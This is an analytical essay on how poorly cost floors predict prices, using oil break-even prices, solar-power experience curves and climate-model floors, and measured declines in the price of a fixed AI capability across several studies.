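In 2026, many producers were slow to drill more even when the oil price was well above their costs. The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the oil price jumped. In March, a survey of oil companies in Texas and neighbouring states by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026) found that they needed an average of $66 a barrel to drill a new well profitably and $43 to cover the operating costs of existing wells. West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude, was selling for $94.65. Yet half of the 34 executives who answered a question about drilling had not changed their plans for the year, and among large producers the share was 69%. Respondents expected a price of $74 at the end of the year, still above the average break-even price for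 a new well. Executives wanted to see where prices would settle, according to Reuters' *Oil executives say price swings make it hard to 'drill, baby, drill'* (2026). By June the Dallas Fed was reporting the fastest growth in activity for several years, so the wait probably lasted only months.

An owner of AI chips, much like the owner of a finished well, gains from any rent above cash cost, so full cost set no lower limit on rents during the chip glut of 2024 and would set none in another. Buyers might stop ordering new chips, as drillers stopped drilling, but this would reduce supply more slowly than in oil. A shale well loses most of its output within a year, whereas a chip can run at full speed until it fails or its owner scraps it. Ending a chip glut therefore depends more on rising demand than ending an oil glut does.

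### Costs that follow the price

Sunk costs explain how the oil price could fall below the break-even price, but the break-even price fell too. Kleinberg and colleagues call it a misconception that the oil price depends on production costs, and argue that production costs depend on the oil price. Between 2004 and 2015, an index of what oil companies pay to build wells and platforms tended to rise after Brent rose and fall after Brent fell.

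Break-even prices rise and fall with the oil price for several reasons. Firms that rent out rigs and fracturing crews raise their prices when demand is high. In a slump they accept any price that beats laying off workers and parking the equipment, so their prices drop towards cash cost. Oil companies also drill mainly their best rock in a slump, which lowers the average cost of the wells they still drill. The rouble fell along with oil, so Russian producers, who pay local contractors in roubles, came under less pressure than Western ones. Some analysts even counted the money that oil-exporting governments needed for their budgets as a production cost, and Kemp pointed out that this spending also rises and falls with the oil price.

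The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated the size of the effect for shale. The average wellhead cost fell from about $63 a barrel in 2014 to $35 in 2016, according to Argus Media's *US shale wellhead costs fall by half* (2017). In Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved drilling, completion and breakeven price*, Rystad put the average fall in break-even prices since 2014 at 47%, and attributed 30% to lower unit costs, mostly cheaper services, and 13% to greater efficiency. These could be shares of the fall or percentage points, but only percentage points fit Rystad's other figures. Rystad's Mlada estimated that break-even prices could rise by 62% if all the temporary savings reversed. A cost that falls from 100 to 53 and then regains 30 points rises by 57%, which is close to that estimate, but it rises by only 27% if it regains 30% of the fall. So lower unit costs, mostly cheaper services, account for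 nearly two-thirds of the fall.

*Impact of downturn on shale development*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives a smaller share for the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, estimating that cheaper services contributed only 30 to 40% of the saving. Later break-even prices also suggest that much of the saving lasted. Mlada's wellhead figures leave out $10 to $15 of other costs, so $35 in 2016 corresponds to roughly $45 to $50 at market prices, and the Dallas Fed's average break-even price in 2019 was $50. But oil never got back to $100 in those years, so service companies had little chance to return to their earlier prices.

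Bernstein's surveys show the same pattern across the world's large producers. *Oil Companies Could Go Bankrupt If Oil Falls, Stays Below $45* reports the 2016 figure and a 40% fall from the 2013 peak, from which the 2013 figure is calculated. The two most recent figures come from *Global Oil Marginal Cost Survey* (Beveridge, Ho and Yuan, 2026).

| Year | Bernstein's marginal cost | Average Brent price |
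|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $92 | $111 |
| 2013 | about $105 | $109 |
| 2016 | $63 | $44 |
| 2025 | $69 | $69 |
| 2026 | $77 (expected) | $90 (Bernstein's assumption) |

Beveridge and colleagues raised their 2026 cost estimate because they expected a higher oil price to push up fuel costs, materials and production taxes. By their figures, a price rise of $21 adds $8 to marginal cost, or about 38 cents per dollar. Running this backwards from 2011 shows what it does to a floor:

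marginal cost = 92 − 0.38 × (111 − price)

Because the cost falls with the price, the two meet at about $80 instead of $92. Between 2013 and 2016, the cost actually fell by about 65 cents for each dollar the price fell, partly because drilling became more efficient. At that rate, they would meet at about $56. An analyst with perfect data on 2011 costs would have estimated far too high a price floor by treating those costs as fixed.

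Bernstein now puts the floor at the marginal cash cost, $39 a barrel, and thinks a lasting price above $130 would probably cause a global recession. A range of $39 to $130 is much easier to defend than a floor of $92, but it is little help in predicting the price in any given year.

### Break-even prices and five-year futures

The best evidence in favour of break-even prices comes from two Dallas Fed economists. In 2019, Plante and Patel reported in *Breakeven oil prices underscore shale's impact on the market* that the survey's average break-even price and the price of WTI futures contracts for delivery five years ahead had moved closely together for several years. The Kansas City Fed's survey of its own region showed the same pattern.

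Plante and Patel's explanation is that the textbook argument also applies to futures, so the five-year price should be close to the cost of the last barrel that buyers will need in five years. Shale had made a lot of oil profitable at $50 to $60 a barrel, so a small rise in price would bring in much more supply and a small fall would hold it back. They thought large price movements were still possible, but expected oil to be "range bound in the near future".

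Break-even prices and futures are correlated, but the correlation doesn't show which drives the other. If oil companies and their suppliers base their plans on the expected price, break-even prices will track futures even if futures don't depend on cost. The survey also did not define "profitably," and answers within the Permian Basin alone ranged from $23 to $70.

Prices soon left that range. Brent averaged $64 a barrel in 2019, $42 in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand, and $101 in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 20 April 2020 the expiring WTI contract settled at minus $37.63 because its holders were about to receive oil and had almost nowhere to store it. The price had briefly fallen below even the cash cost of production. Stopping a well is difficult and expensive, so a producer may briefly pay someone to take its oil.

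Over a longer period, cost estimates did better. In May 2015 Goldman Sachs cut its Brent forecast for 2016 to 2018 to $65 because shale had become cheaper. Edison Group's *What's the marginal cost of oil supply* (2015) argued for about $80, since shale alone could not replace the output of ageing fields. Brent averaged $66.50 in nominal terms from 2015 to 2025, close to Goldman's figure. But the annual average was within 10% of that level in only four of the eleven years, and Brent averaged $56 over the three years Goldman was forecasting. An accurate estimate of the long-run average would therefore have been little help in predicting the price in a particular year.

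Long-dated futures were steadier than spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery. After the crash, long-dated futures fell by almost half and then settled at around $55, roughly the price at which shale companies start drilling, according to a 2017 commentary published by the energy institute IENE. World Oil's *Forget about oil at $80. The big rally is in forward prices* reported that spot Brent reached $80 in May 2018 while the five-year price was only $63.50. This steadiness ended in 2022, when WTI for delivery in three years rose to about $80 after trading between $40 and $60 for seven years, according to AEGIS Hedging's *Headline Oil Prices Fall, But Curve Shifts Higher*.

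A futures price can hold steady for years and still be a poor forecast. Between 2010 and mid-2012, Brent for delivery in December 2015 traded at $84 to $109, but when that month came, Brent was below $40 (EIA, *Crude oil prices started 2015 relatively low, ended the year lower*, 2016). For about three years up to early 2018, Brent for delivery five years ahead stayed at roughly $55 to $60. Those prices were for deliveries between 2020 and early 2023, and Brent averaged $42 in 2020, $71 in 2021 and $101 in 2022.

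Hedging may also have made futures prices a less reliable guide to costs. In August 2015 Reuters reported in Lincoln Daily News that shale producers were selling so much of their future output in advance that they were pushing down futures prices for years ahead, which hadn't happened in the 2008 crash. Part of that drop would have reflected producers' need for protection against falling prices rather than lower costs.

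CME Group's *Implications of WTI Oil Futures in Backwardation Amid the Supply Crunch* (2026) reported in April that WTI for December delivery was up to $40 cheaper than for May or June, and that its price had been far more stable. Traders seemed to expect oil to fall to the mid-$70s by the end of the year, close to what the oil executives had told the Dallas Fed. But on 26 November Brent, which usually sells for a few dollars more than WTI, closed at $96.57, according to Dow Jones' *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026).

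## Minimum costs in solar power models, and how they were broken

Oil analysts went wrong mainly by choosing the wrong cost and assuming it would not change. The builders of climate and energy models instead underestimated how much solar power technology would improve.

### The experience curve

Since Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, researchers have found that the unit cost of many products falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

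cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^−ω

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^−ω. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%. A panel that costs $1.00 when makers have produced 100 panels costs $0.77 at 200, $0.59 at 400 and $0.45 at 800. After ten doublings it costs $0.07.

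The curve has no lower limit, but each doubling takes as many panels as makers have produced in all the years before. Solar kept up the pace because its cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, which implies a cost decline of 11% a year. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall after inflation, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

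### Why modellers added floors

Integrated assessment models, which inform the UN's climate reports, calculate the cheapest way to supply energy while meeting a climate target. Many include an experience curve for solar, so building more solar makes it cheaper, which leads the model to build still more. Many also assume that planners know all future costs, so it pays to buy expensive panels early to make later ones cheap.

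Without limits, such a model can show solar growing faster than its builders think factories and societies could manage. So they capped how much solar could be added each year and set floor costs, fixed levels below which solar's cost could never fall. Some builders also did this because the feedback can give a model several competing solutions and make it hard to solve.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked for evidence behind these floors and found none. Most floors probably came from the modellers' own judgement. Way and colleagues also saw no obvious sign in a database of more than 100 technologies that learning slows as a technology matures, which was one justification for the floors.

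A cost floor affects forecasts long before the cost reaches it, because modellers commonly let the cost approach the floor gradually. If they put a floor of $0.40 under the $1.00 panel, for example, only the remaining $0.60 follows the experience curve.

| Doublings of production | Cost without a floor | Cost with a $0.40 floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.77 | $0.86 |
| 3 | $0.45 | $0.67 |
| 5 | $0.27 | $0.56 |
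| 10 | $0.07 | $0.44 |

After three doublings the true cost is still above $0.40, so nobody could yet tell that the floor was wrong, even though it has already raised the projected cost by almost half.

### How the projections turned out

Way and colleagues collected minimum costs for solar systems that modellers published between 1997 and 2020, and found that actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Newer versions of the same models often had lower minimums, but the modellers gave little explanation of how they chose the new values.

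They also examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and at least $54 on any of them, but it actually cost about $20.

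The average projection matches what the panel curve would give for a single doubling of production over ten years, although production had historically doubled about every two years. So the models projected too little solar as well as too high a cost, and each error made the other worse.

Modellers call these figures projections, meaning answers to "what if" questions, and some of the 2,905 scenarios assumed weak climate policy. But even the scenarios with the strongest policies and fastest innovation had costs well above the real ones. It is less clear how much of the error came from the floors. Way and colleagues think the floors and construction limits together were probably an important cause, but they left it to others to rerun the models without them. A 2010 forecast that simply extended solar's experience curve was far more accurate than any of the models' projections from that time.

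In pv magazine's *The future arrived early*, researchers who reviewed 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios write that most still put the cost of large solar plants in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt, although the global average is already about $500. The lower projections leave room for a large fall, but the highest imply that solar will become more expensive over the next quarter-century.

Some floors are easier to defend. Farmers won't sell a crop as fuel for less than they can get for it as food, so the price of food sets a minimum for the cost of bioenergy. The cost of a solar panel also depends partly on commodities. Global Times' *LONGi Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of 11.19 Billion yuan* (2026) mentions rising prices for silver paste and polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, as a burden on Longi, one of the largest panel makers. If $0.10 of the $1.00 panel were silver and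 only the rest followed the curve, the panel would cost about $0.17 after ten doublings, not $0.07. But this floor assumes that makers never learn to use less silver. Way and colleagues argue that processing accounts for most of the cost of solar-grade silicon and gets cheaper with experience.

### Testing forecasts that have no floor

Way and colleagues replaced the floors with a range of possible costs around the experience curve. In the method they use, which Lafond and colleagues developed, the cost each year follows the curve plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain further ahead:

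variance of the error ≈ 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is in the logarithm of the cost, σ measures how much the cost varies around the curve from year to year, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The τ term accounts for future shocks, and the τ²/m term for error in estimating the speed of the decline from a limited record. The factor of 1.37 adjusts for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next.

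For solar, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. If panels cost $1.00 today and production keeps growing at its historical rate, the central forecast for ten years ahead is $0.30, with a 95% range of $0.09 to $0.97. The method therefore predicts with some confidence that the price will fall, but not by how much.

To test such ranges, the researchers fitted the method to only the six years of data before each past date, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made roughly 6,000 of these forecasts across about 50 technologies. According to Way and colleagues, the actual errors closely matched the predicted errors, however far ahead the forecast was.

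The forecast ranges fit the outcomes well partly because Farmer and Lafond adjusted them to. They tested a simpler rule, under which costs fall by a constant percentage a year regardless of production. When they treated each year's shock as independent, squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They then let shocks carry over from one year to the next and chose the strength of the carry-over, 0.63, that made the ranges fit. Estimates taken directly from the cost data averaged only 0.25, and ranges calculated with that value failed a statistical test. The adjustment was modest, since it set one number for more than 6,000 forecasts. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

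Lafond and colleagues gave the experience-curve version of the test another advantage that real forecasters lack by assuming that future production was known. In practice the two rules perform about equally well, since production usually grows at a steady rate and the rules then imply the same decline. When growth slows, the experience curve predicts slower cost declines, but the constant yearly rule does not. Which rule is right then depends on whether production causes the decline. American arms production in the Second World War offers a rare test, since the government ordered weapons to win the war and not because they had become cheap. A study that Way and colleagues cite attributed about half of the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend over time.

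### Most technologies do not get steadily cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear power. Their test therefore shows how reliably an established cost decline continues, but not whether a new technology will have one.

Way and colleagues divide technologies into a large group whose costs have stayed roughly flat after inflation and a small group whose costs have fallen exponentially for decades. Oil, coal and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Extraction has improved enormously, but companies have used up the easy deposits and moved on to harder ones, which has roughly cancelled out the gains. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

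The rate is uncertain even within the improving group. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a review of 13 studies whose estimates for solar ranged from 10% to 47% per doubling, depending partly on the years and regions covered. After five doublings, a $1.00 panel would cost $0.59 at the lowest rate and $0.04 at the highest.

### Panels sold below cost

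Gambhir and colleagues also warn that researchers often use prices in place of costs, because companies keep their costs secret. Recent events in China show how much the two can differ. In October 2024, as panel prices collapsed, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association published a minimum bid of 0.68 yuan, about $0.09, per watt. PV Tech describes this as a calculated cash cost and reports that the association declared lower bids illegal. Yicai Global's *Finally no roll price?* gives the calculation: 0.269 yuan for the cell, 0.106 for glass, 0.046 for film, 0.091 for the frame and 0.091 for everything else, or 0.603 before tax.

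This cost floor was itemized from current data and backed by a legal argument. Within weeks, a subsidiary of a state-owned energy group had capped bids at 0.6313 yuan, nearly 10% below the association's latest estimate, and had not answered the association's warning letter, according to Yicai Global.

The losses have continued. Energy Connects' *China's Solar Industry Signals Hope Despite More Heavy Losses* reports that four of the biggest makers lost more than 13 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) in the first half of 2025, and that some companies sold below cost. In July 2026 pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reported that Tongwei, JA, Longi and Trina all expected to lose money again. Makers did respond by cutting output. Caixin Global (2026) reports that panel production fell by 35.1% from a year earlier and that panel prices rose by 3%, while polysilicon, wafers and cells became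 28% to 42% cheaper.

TaiyangNews' *LONGi's H1 2026 Module Shipments Drop As BC Sales Rise* reports that Longi lost money on some large orders but still had a positive gross margin. Its sales as a whole thus covered the direct cost of production but not the full cost, as with oil wells in a slump. This suggests that module prices were between those two costs.

The glut makes solar's price history a flawed measure of learning, because some of the recent fall came from manufacturers selling at a loss and could reverse. It also shows that forecasts need wide ranges. Farmer and Lafond's central forecast, a 10% yearly fall from $0.82 in 2013, gives about $0.27 a watt for 2024, three times the association's minimum, but their formula gives a 95% range of about $0.06 to $1.20. The comparison is rough, because the forecast was for average prices worldwide and Chinese panels are cheaper.

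### Which group AI belongs to

AI chips seem to belong to the improving group. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, of DRAM memory by 36% and of hard disks by 44%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar fall of 30% to 41% a year for computation on new AI chips. Gambhir and colleagues cite research that links fast learning to small units, simple designs and large numbers. AI chips are complex, but factories make millions of identical ones.

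Data centres have less in common with solar panels than chips do. Builders put up a few very large sites, each with its own grid connection, and the electricity comes from a market where fuel prices have no downward trend. These costs could become a minimum cost, like the silver in a panel. They have not so far, because the energy used per computation has fallen about as fast as the chips' price. The forecast would also apply only to the cost of a computation, not to the price of renting a chip for an hour, which rose in 2026.

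It is harder to fit an experience curve to AI software. The price of a fixed capability has fallen much faster than the price of solar ever did, but the record is short. An experience curve also needs a measure of cumulative production, and for software it is unclear whether to count tokens sold, models trained or money spent on research. The choice would affect the forecast. If research spending drives the improvement, progress should slow when spending stops growing exponentially, but not if software improves at its own pace regardless of spending.

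A decade of steady decline, across several tests and through at least one slump in investment, would put software firmly in the improving group. Until then, the record supports only very wide forecasts under the formula. Du's token prices start in 2020, which gives about six yearly changes, barely more than the minimum in the backtest. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. With five yearly changes and shocks as large as those of transistors, the 95% range runs from about one-sixth of the central forecast to six times it after five years, and from about one-twentieth to twenty times after ten.

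## How fast the price of a given AI capability has fallen

AI capability has no agreed unit like the watt in solar power, so an analyst who wants to track its price first has to choose a test and a score on that test to stand for the capability. The analyst then lists the models that reached the score, with their prices and release dates, and keeps only those that were cheaper than every earlier one. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the remaining prices against release date gives the yearly rate of decline.

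In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI did this for six tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each. The table shows the cheapest models that matched GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score of 33%. Prices are per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

| Date | Cheapest model at or above 33% | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
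| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows a 40-fold fall per year, while using only the first and last prices gives a 27-fold fall per year. Neither rate describes the path very well, because the price fell almost 300-fold in fourteen months and then barely changed over the next seven.

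The qualifying score is also low. Random guessing would score about 25%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores at around 3 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku, which accounts for the largest single price drop, only just qualified.

### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score on a test fell, for many combinations of test and score. The yearly falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, and the median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI used only models released since January 2024.

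The 900-fold annual fall is extrapolated from a line fitted to four models released within seven months of 2024, and no price in the data fell that much in a year. Over those months, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. The last of the four, Microsoft's small model Phi 4, exactly matched GPT-4o's score of 53%. If it had scored one point lower, the next cheap models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same method would have given roughly 150-fold.

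Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found much slower declines. They measured the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. This matters for reasoning models, which Epoch AI had left out, because they can be cheap per token but write far more tokens. The researchers then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

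| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software repair is based on only 13 data points, so it includes the possibility that the price did not fall. This is unfortunate because that test is the closest to work people pay for.

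Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's: they counted the tokens used, left out the market's early years, and had nearly ten times as many models per test. Counting tokens probably explains only part of the gap. When Epoch AI checked six of its own trends against the full cost of running the test, the largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall. But that check could not include reasoning models, for which the difference should be greatest.

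The price of a given capability has fallen much faster for harder tasks. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by science score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold a year in the bottom band.

A third measurement comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) grouped models by their scores on an index of eight tests and tracked the lowest input token price in each group. For models in GPT-4's class, that price fell about a thousandfold in two years, or 32-fold a year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reported roughly the same fall in a 2026 version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. These are prices per token, so they don't reflect any increase in the number of tokens a task needs.

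Du's rates are slower still. He finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among economy models, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.6 years among flagships, or yearly falls of 47%, 36% and 18%. But he sorted models largely by price, so his tiers do not hold capability constant. A model that becomes cheap enough moves down a tier, and its fall in price does not count toward the trend.

Du also has a measure of progress that accounts for quality. It rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% during 2025, a year in which Gundlach and colleagues found rapid price declines. The likely reason is that Du rates models by quality points per dollar and compares them all with the best ratio on the market. In March 2026 the two models with the best ratios cost $0.01 per million tokens. If such a model scores 50 points, it provides 5,000 points per dollar. If the price of a model that scores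 95 then drops from $10 to $1, its ratio rises from 9.5 points per dollar to 95, and the best ratio is unchanged. Du's measure therefore follows the cheapest models, whose prices had little room left to fall, and misses most of the price changes for harder capabilities.

### Hardware, software and margins

A capability can become cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar, models need less arithmetic for the same result, or sellers accept a smaller margin. Demirer and his co-authors name these three causes in their 2026 article, as quoted in asator's newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, but they don't measure how much each contributed.

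Gundlach and colleagues do. They assume that providers sell open-weight models at close to cost, because anyone with the hardware can run them. The decline in open-weight prices should then reflect only hardware and software. Dividing it by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year for a given amount of computation, leaves the contribution of software. Any faster decline among models in general they put down to shrinking margins. Applied to their estimates for the two tests with enough data, the method gives these yearly factors:

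| | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better software and smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Lower margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The software estimates are close to each other, but the margin estimates are not. The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both tests, so the data are consistent with no change in margins. Epoch AI also looked for falling margins and found no clear evidence of them.

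Du attributes more of the decline to competition. A statistical test puts the sharpest break in his price series at May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. He takes this as the start of a price war. The timing is consistent with that, but better technology could also have contributed, since DeepSeek's models need much less computation per token.

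The hardware estimate depends on the arithmetic precision at which chips are measured, and the 30% is for 16-bit arithmetic. Using the 41% that Zheng and colleagues found at the lowest precision would raise the hardware factor to 1.7 and lower the software factor on the science questions to 2.7. Du instead finds that hardware contributed practically nothing (minus 0.9%) and assigns almost the entire decline to a residual. That residual includes everything the measured inputs don't explain, including lower margins, so it doesn't measure software progress alone.

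Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with the roughly threefold gain from better models in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that gain accumulated between 2023 and 2025, so the yearly factor was lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts the 3.2-fold estimate, with its interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that it is close to the rate at which developers have reduced the computation needed for training. A factor of about 3 a year therefore seems reasonable, but 2 would not be surprising.

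### When a smaller model matches a larger one

Cost floors go out of date because of software progress. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, which scored 50% on the science questions and sold for $3.50 per million tokens. Less than five months later Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 53% and sold for $0.12. The larger model had about 29 times as many parameters and cost about 29 times as much. The two ratios match partly by luck, but cost per token rises with the number of parameters a chip has to fetch and multiply.

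An analyst's July estimate of the minimum cost of serving the 405-billion-parameter model could have been right about the chips, the batch size and the electricity, and it would still have been right for that model in December. By then, though, half of these science questions could be answered correctly for less, so customers who wanted only that had no reason to pay that much.

The price of matching Llama 3.1 405B did not fall for every use at once. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Phi 4 scored lower than Llama's 87%. The price of matching that score dropped only in February 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. Small models seem to catch up with large ones sooner on reasoning than on recall, perhaps because storing facts takes up parameters.

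If software improvements cut the cost of a given capability 3.2-fold a year, a cost floor calculated for today's best model will be about ten times too high after two years, even if the analyst predicts chip prices perfectly. At the total rate of 5.3-fold a year estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of a given capability would fall about 4,000-fold in five years, compared with the tenfold fall that Gartner forecasts for a model of fixed size. The 4,000-fold figure is not very reliable because it extrapolates nineteen months of data over five years.

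A price floor based on hardware costs may work reasonably well for tasks that small models already handle, but very badly for tasks that still need a large one. The 1.7-fold yearly fall in the lowest band is about what cheaper low-precision hardware would produce without software improvements. Once a very small model can do a job, developers have little left to shrink, and the price of that job may fall only as fast as chips improve. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions stalled at about $0.12, near the $0.07 charged for the cheapest model of any kind.

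### What the tests leave out

All of these rates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. Developers can undermine this assumption by training on test questions, accidentally or deliberately, or by using what they know about a test to guide training. Epoch AI thinks the second practice has become more common since 2024. Small models may gain the most from it, because developers often train them on the output of larger models, which seems to improve their answers to test questions more than to unfamiliar problems. Since the lowest prices are also for small models, the measured price declines are probably faster than the real ones.

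Demirer and colleagues found that models with nearly the same index score can differ in price by a factor of up to 100, and that the expensive ones keep their customers. Some customers pay for speed, reliability or a familiar brand. Others may have noticed that the cheap model does worse on their own work.

The choice of prices also affects the result. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider's price for each model, while Epoch AI used the developer's own price or, where the developer sold no access, the median across providers. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded price increases that occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model, reasoning that these do not reflect technical progress. That is sensible for measuring technology, but customers who depend on the old model do pay more.

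Finally, buyers have to switch models to benefit. Among all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the confidence interval includes an increase. According to Demirer and colleagues, most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in fewer than 1% of weeks, compared with about 10% for open models. A company that kept using the same closed model would usually have seen no price decline.

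### The rising cost of the best result

While each capability became cheaper, reaching the highest available score became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. In their example of how both trends can hold at once, the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

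Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. On the science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software repair, where the best models improved 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

Prices per token have not always fallen for the most advanced models. Du notes that OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o. By his count, reasoning models cost 83 times as much per token as other models in the third quarter of 2024, half as much as other models in early 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, and 23 times as much in the following quarter. His reported average premium of 31.5 therefore does not match the premium in any actual quarter.

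The question is especially important for agents, because they can use enormous numbers of tokens on one task. The research organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined the cost of this growth in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Using a METR chart of spending against task length, he divided the cost of a task by the hours a human would need for it.

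Each agent has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. That minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it.

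Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising over time, which seems generous. The chart covers only a handful of models, and he did not plot cost against release date. Grok 4 came out after o3, yet its lowest hourly cost was a hundredth of o3's. He also suspected that METR's estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high, and his most striking figures come from those models. These problems don't undermine his narrower point that an agent working at the limit of its ability can cost as much as a person, so AI may be able to do a task before it is worth paying for.

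Ord had also argued that the burden would persist, because developers pay for training once but users pay for long reasoning every time. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI responded in February 2026, and gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* summarises his argument. Denain accepted that newer training methods make models use more tokens, but held that the cost of reaching any given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year. His example was FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million.

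The 8.6-fold fall over eight months is in the number of tokens used, so the fall in cost also depends on each model's price per token. If GPT-5.2's tokens were three times as expensive, the cost would have fallen 2.9-fold. That is still about fivefold a year, at the bottom of Denain's range. He also warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones can fail on unfamiliar problems, and that there is probably a minimum size below which a model cannot work as a general agent.

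The two positions are compatible, since Ord describes the cost of a new result on the day it becomes possible and Denain describes how that cost changes afterwards. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human rate of $120 within six to eight months. If half of attempts fail, so that the buyer pays for two on average, the wait is nine to thirteen months. Ord's lag would keep growing only if each new generation started out more expensive relative to human work than the one before. If that ratio tripled every year, the wait would grow by six to eight months each year.

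### The average price buyers paid

Demirer and colleagues also calculated the average price of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used in 2025, weighting each model by its use. Input tokens stayed near $1 per million all year, and output tokens moved between about $2 and $4 with no clear trend. Over the same period, the index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. As prices fell, customers moved to better models instead of paying less per token, much as computer buyers have long done.

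Few buyers chose the best model available. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the strongest models, and people who wanted translations used some of the weakest. The average price therefore also depends on what people use AI for, so a surge in translation would lower it even if no list price changed.

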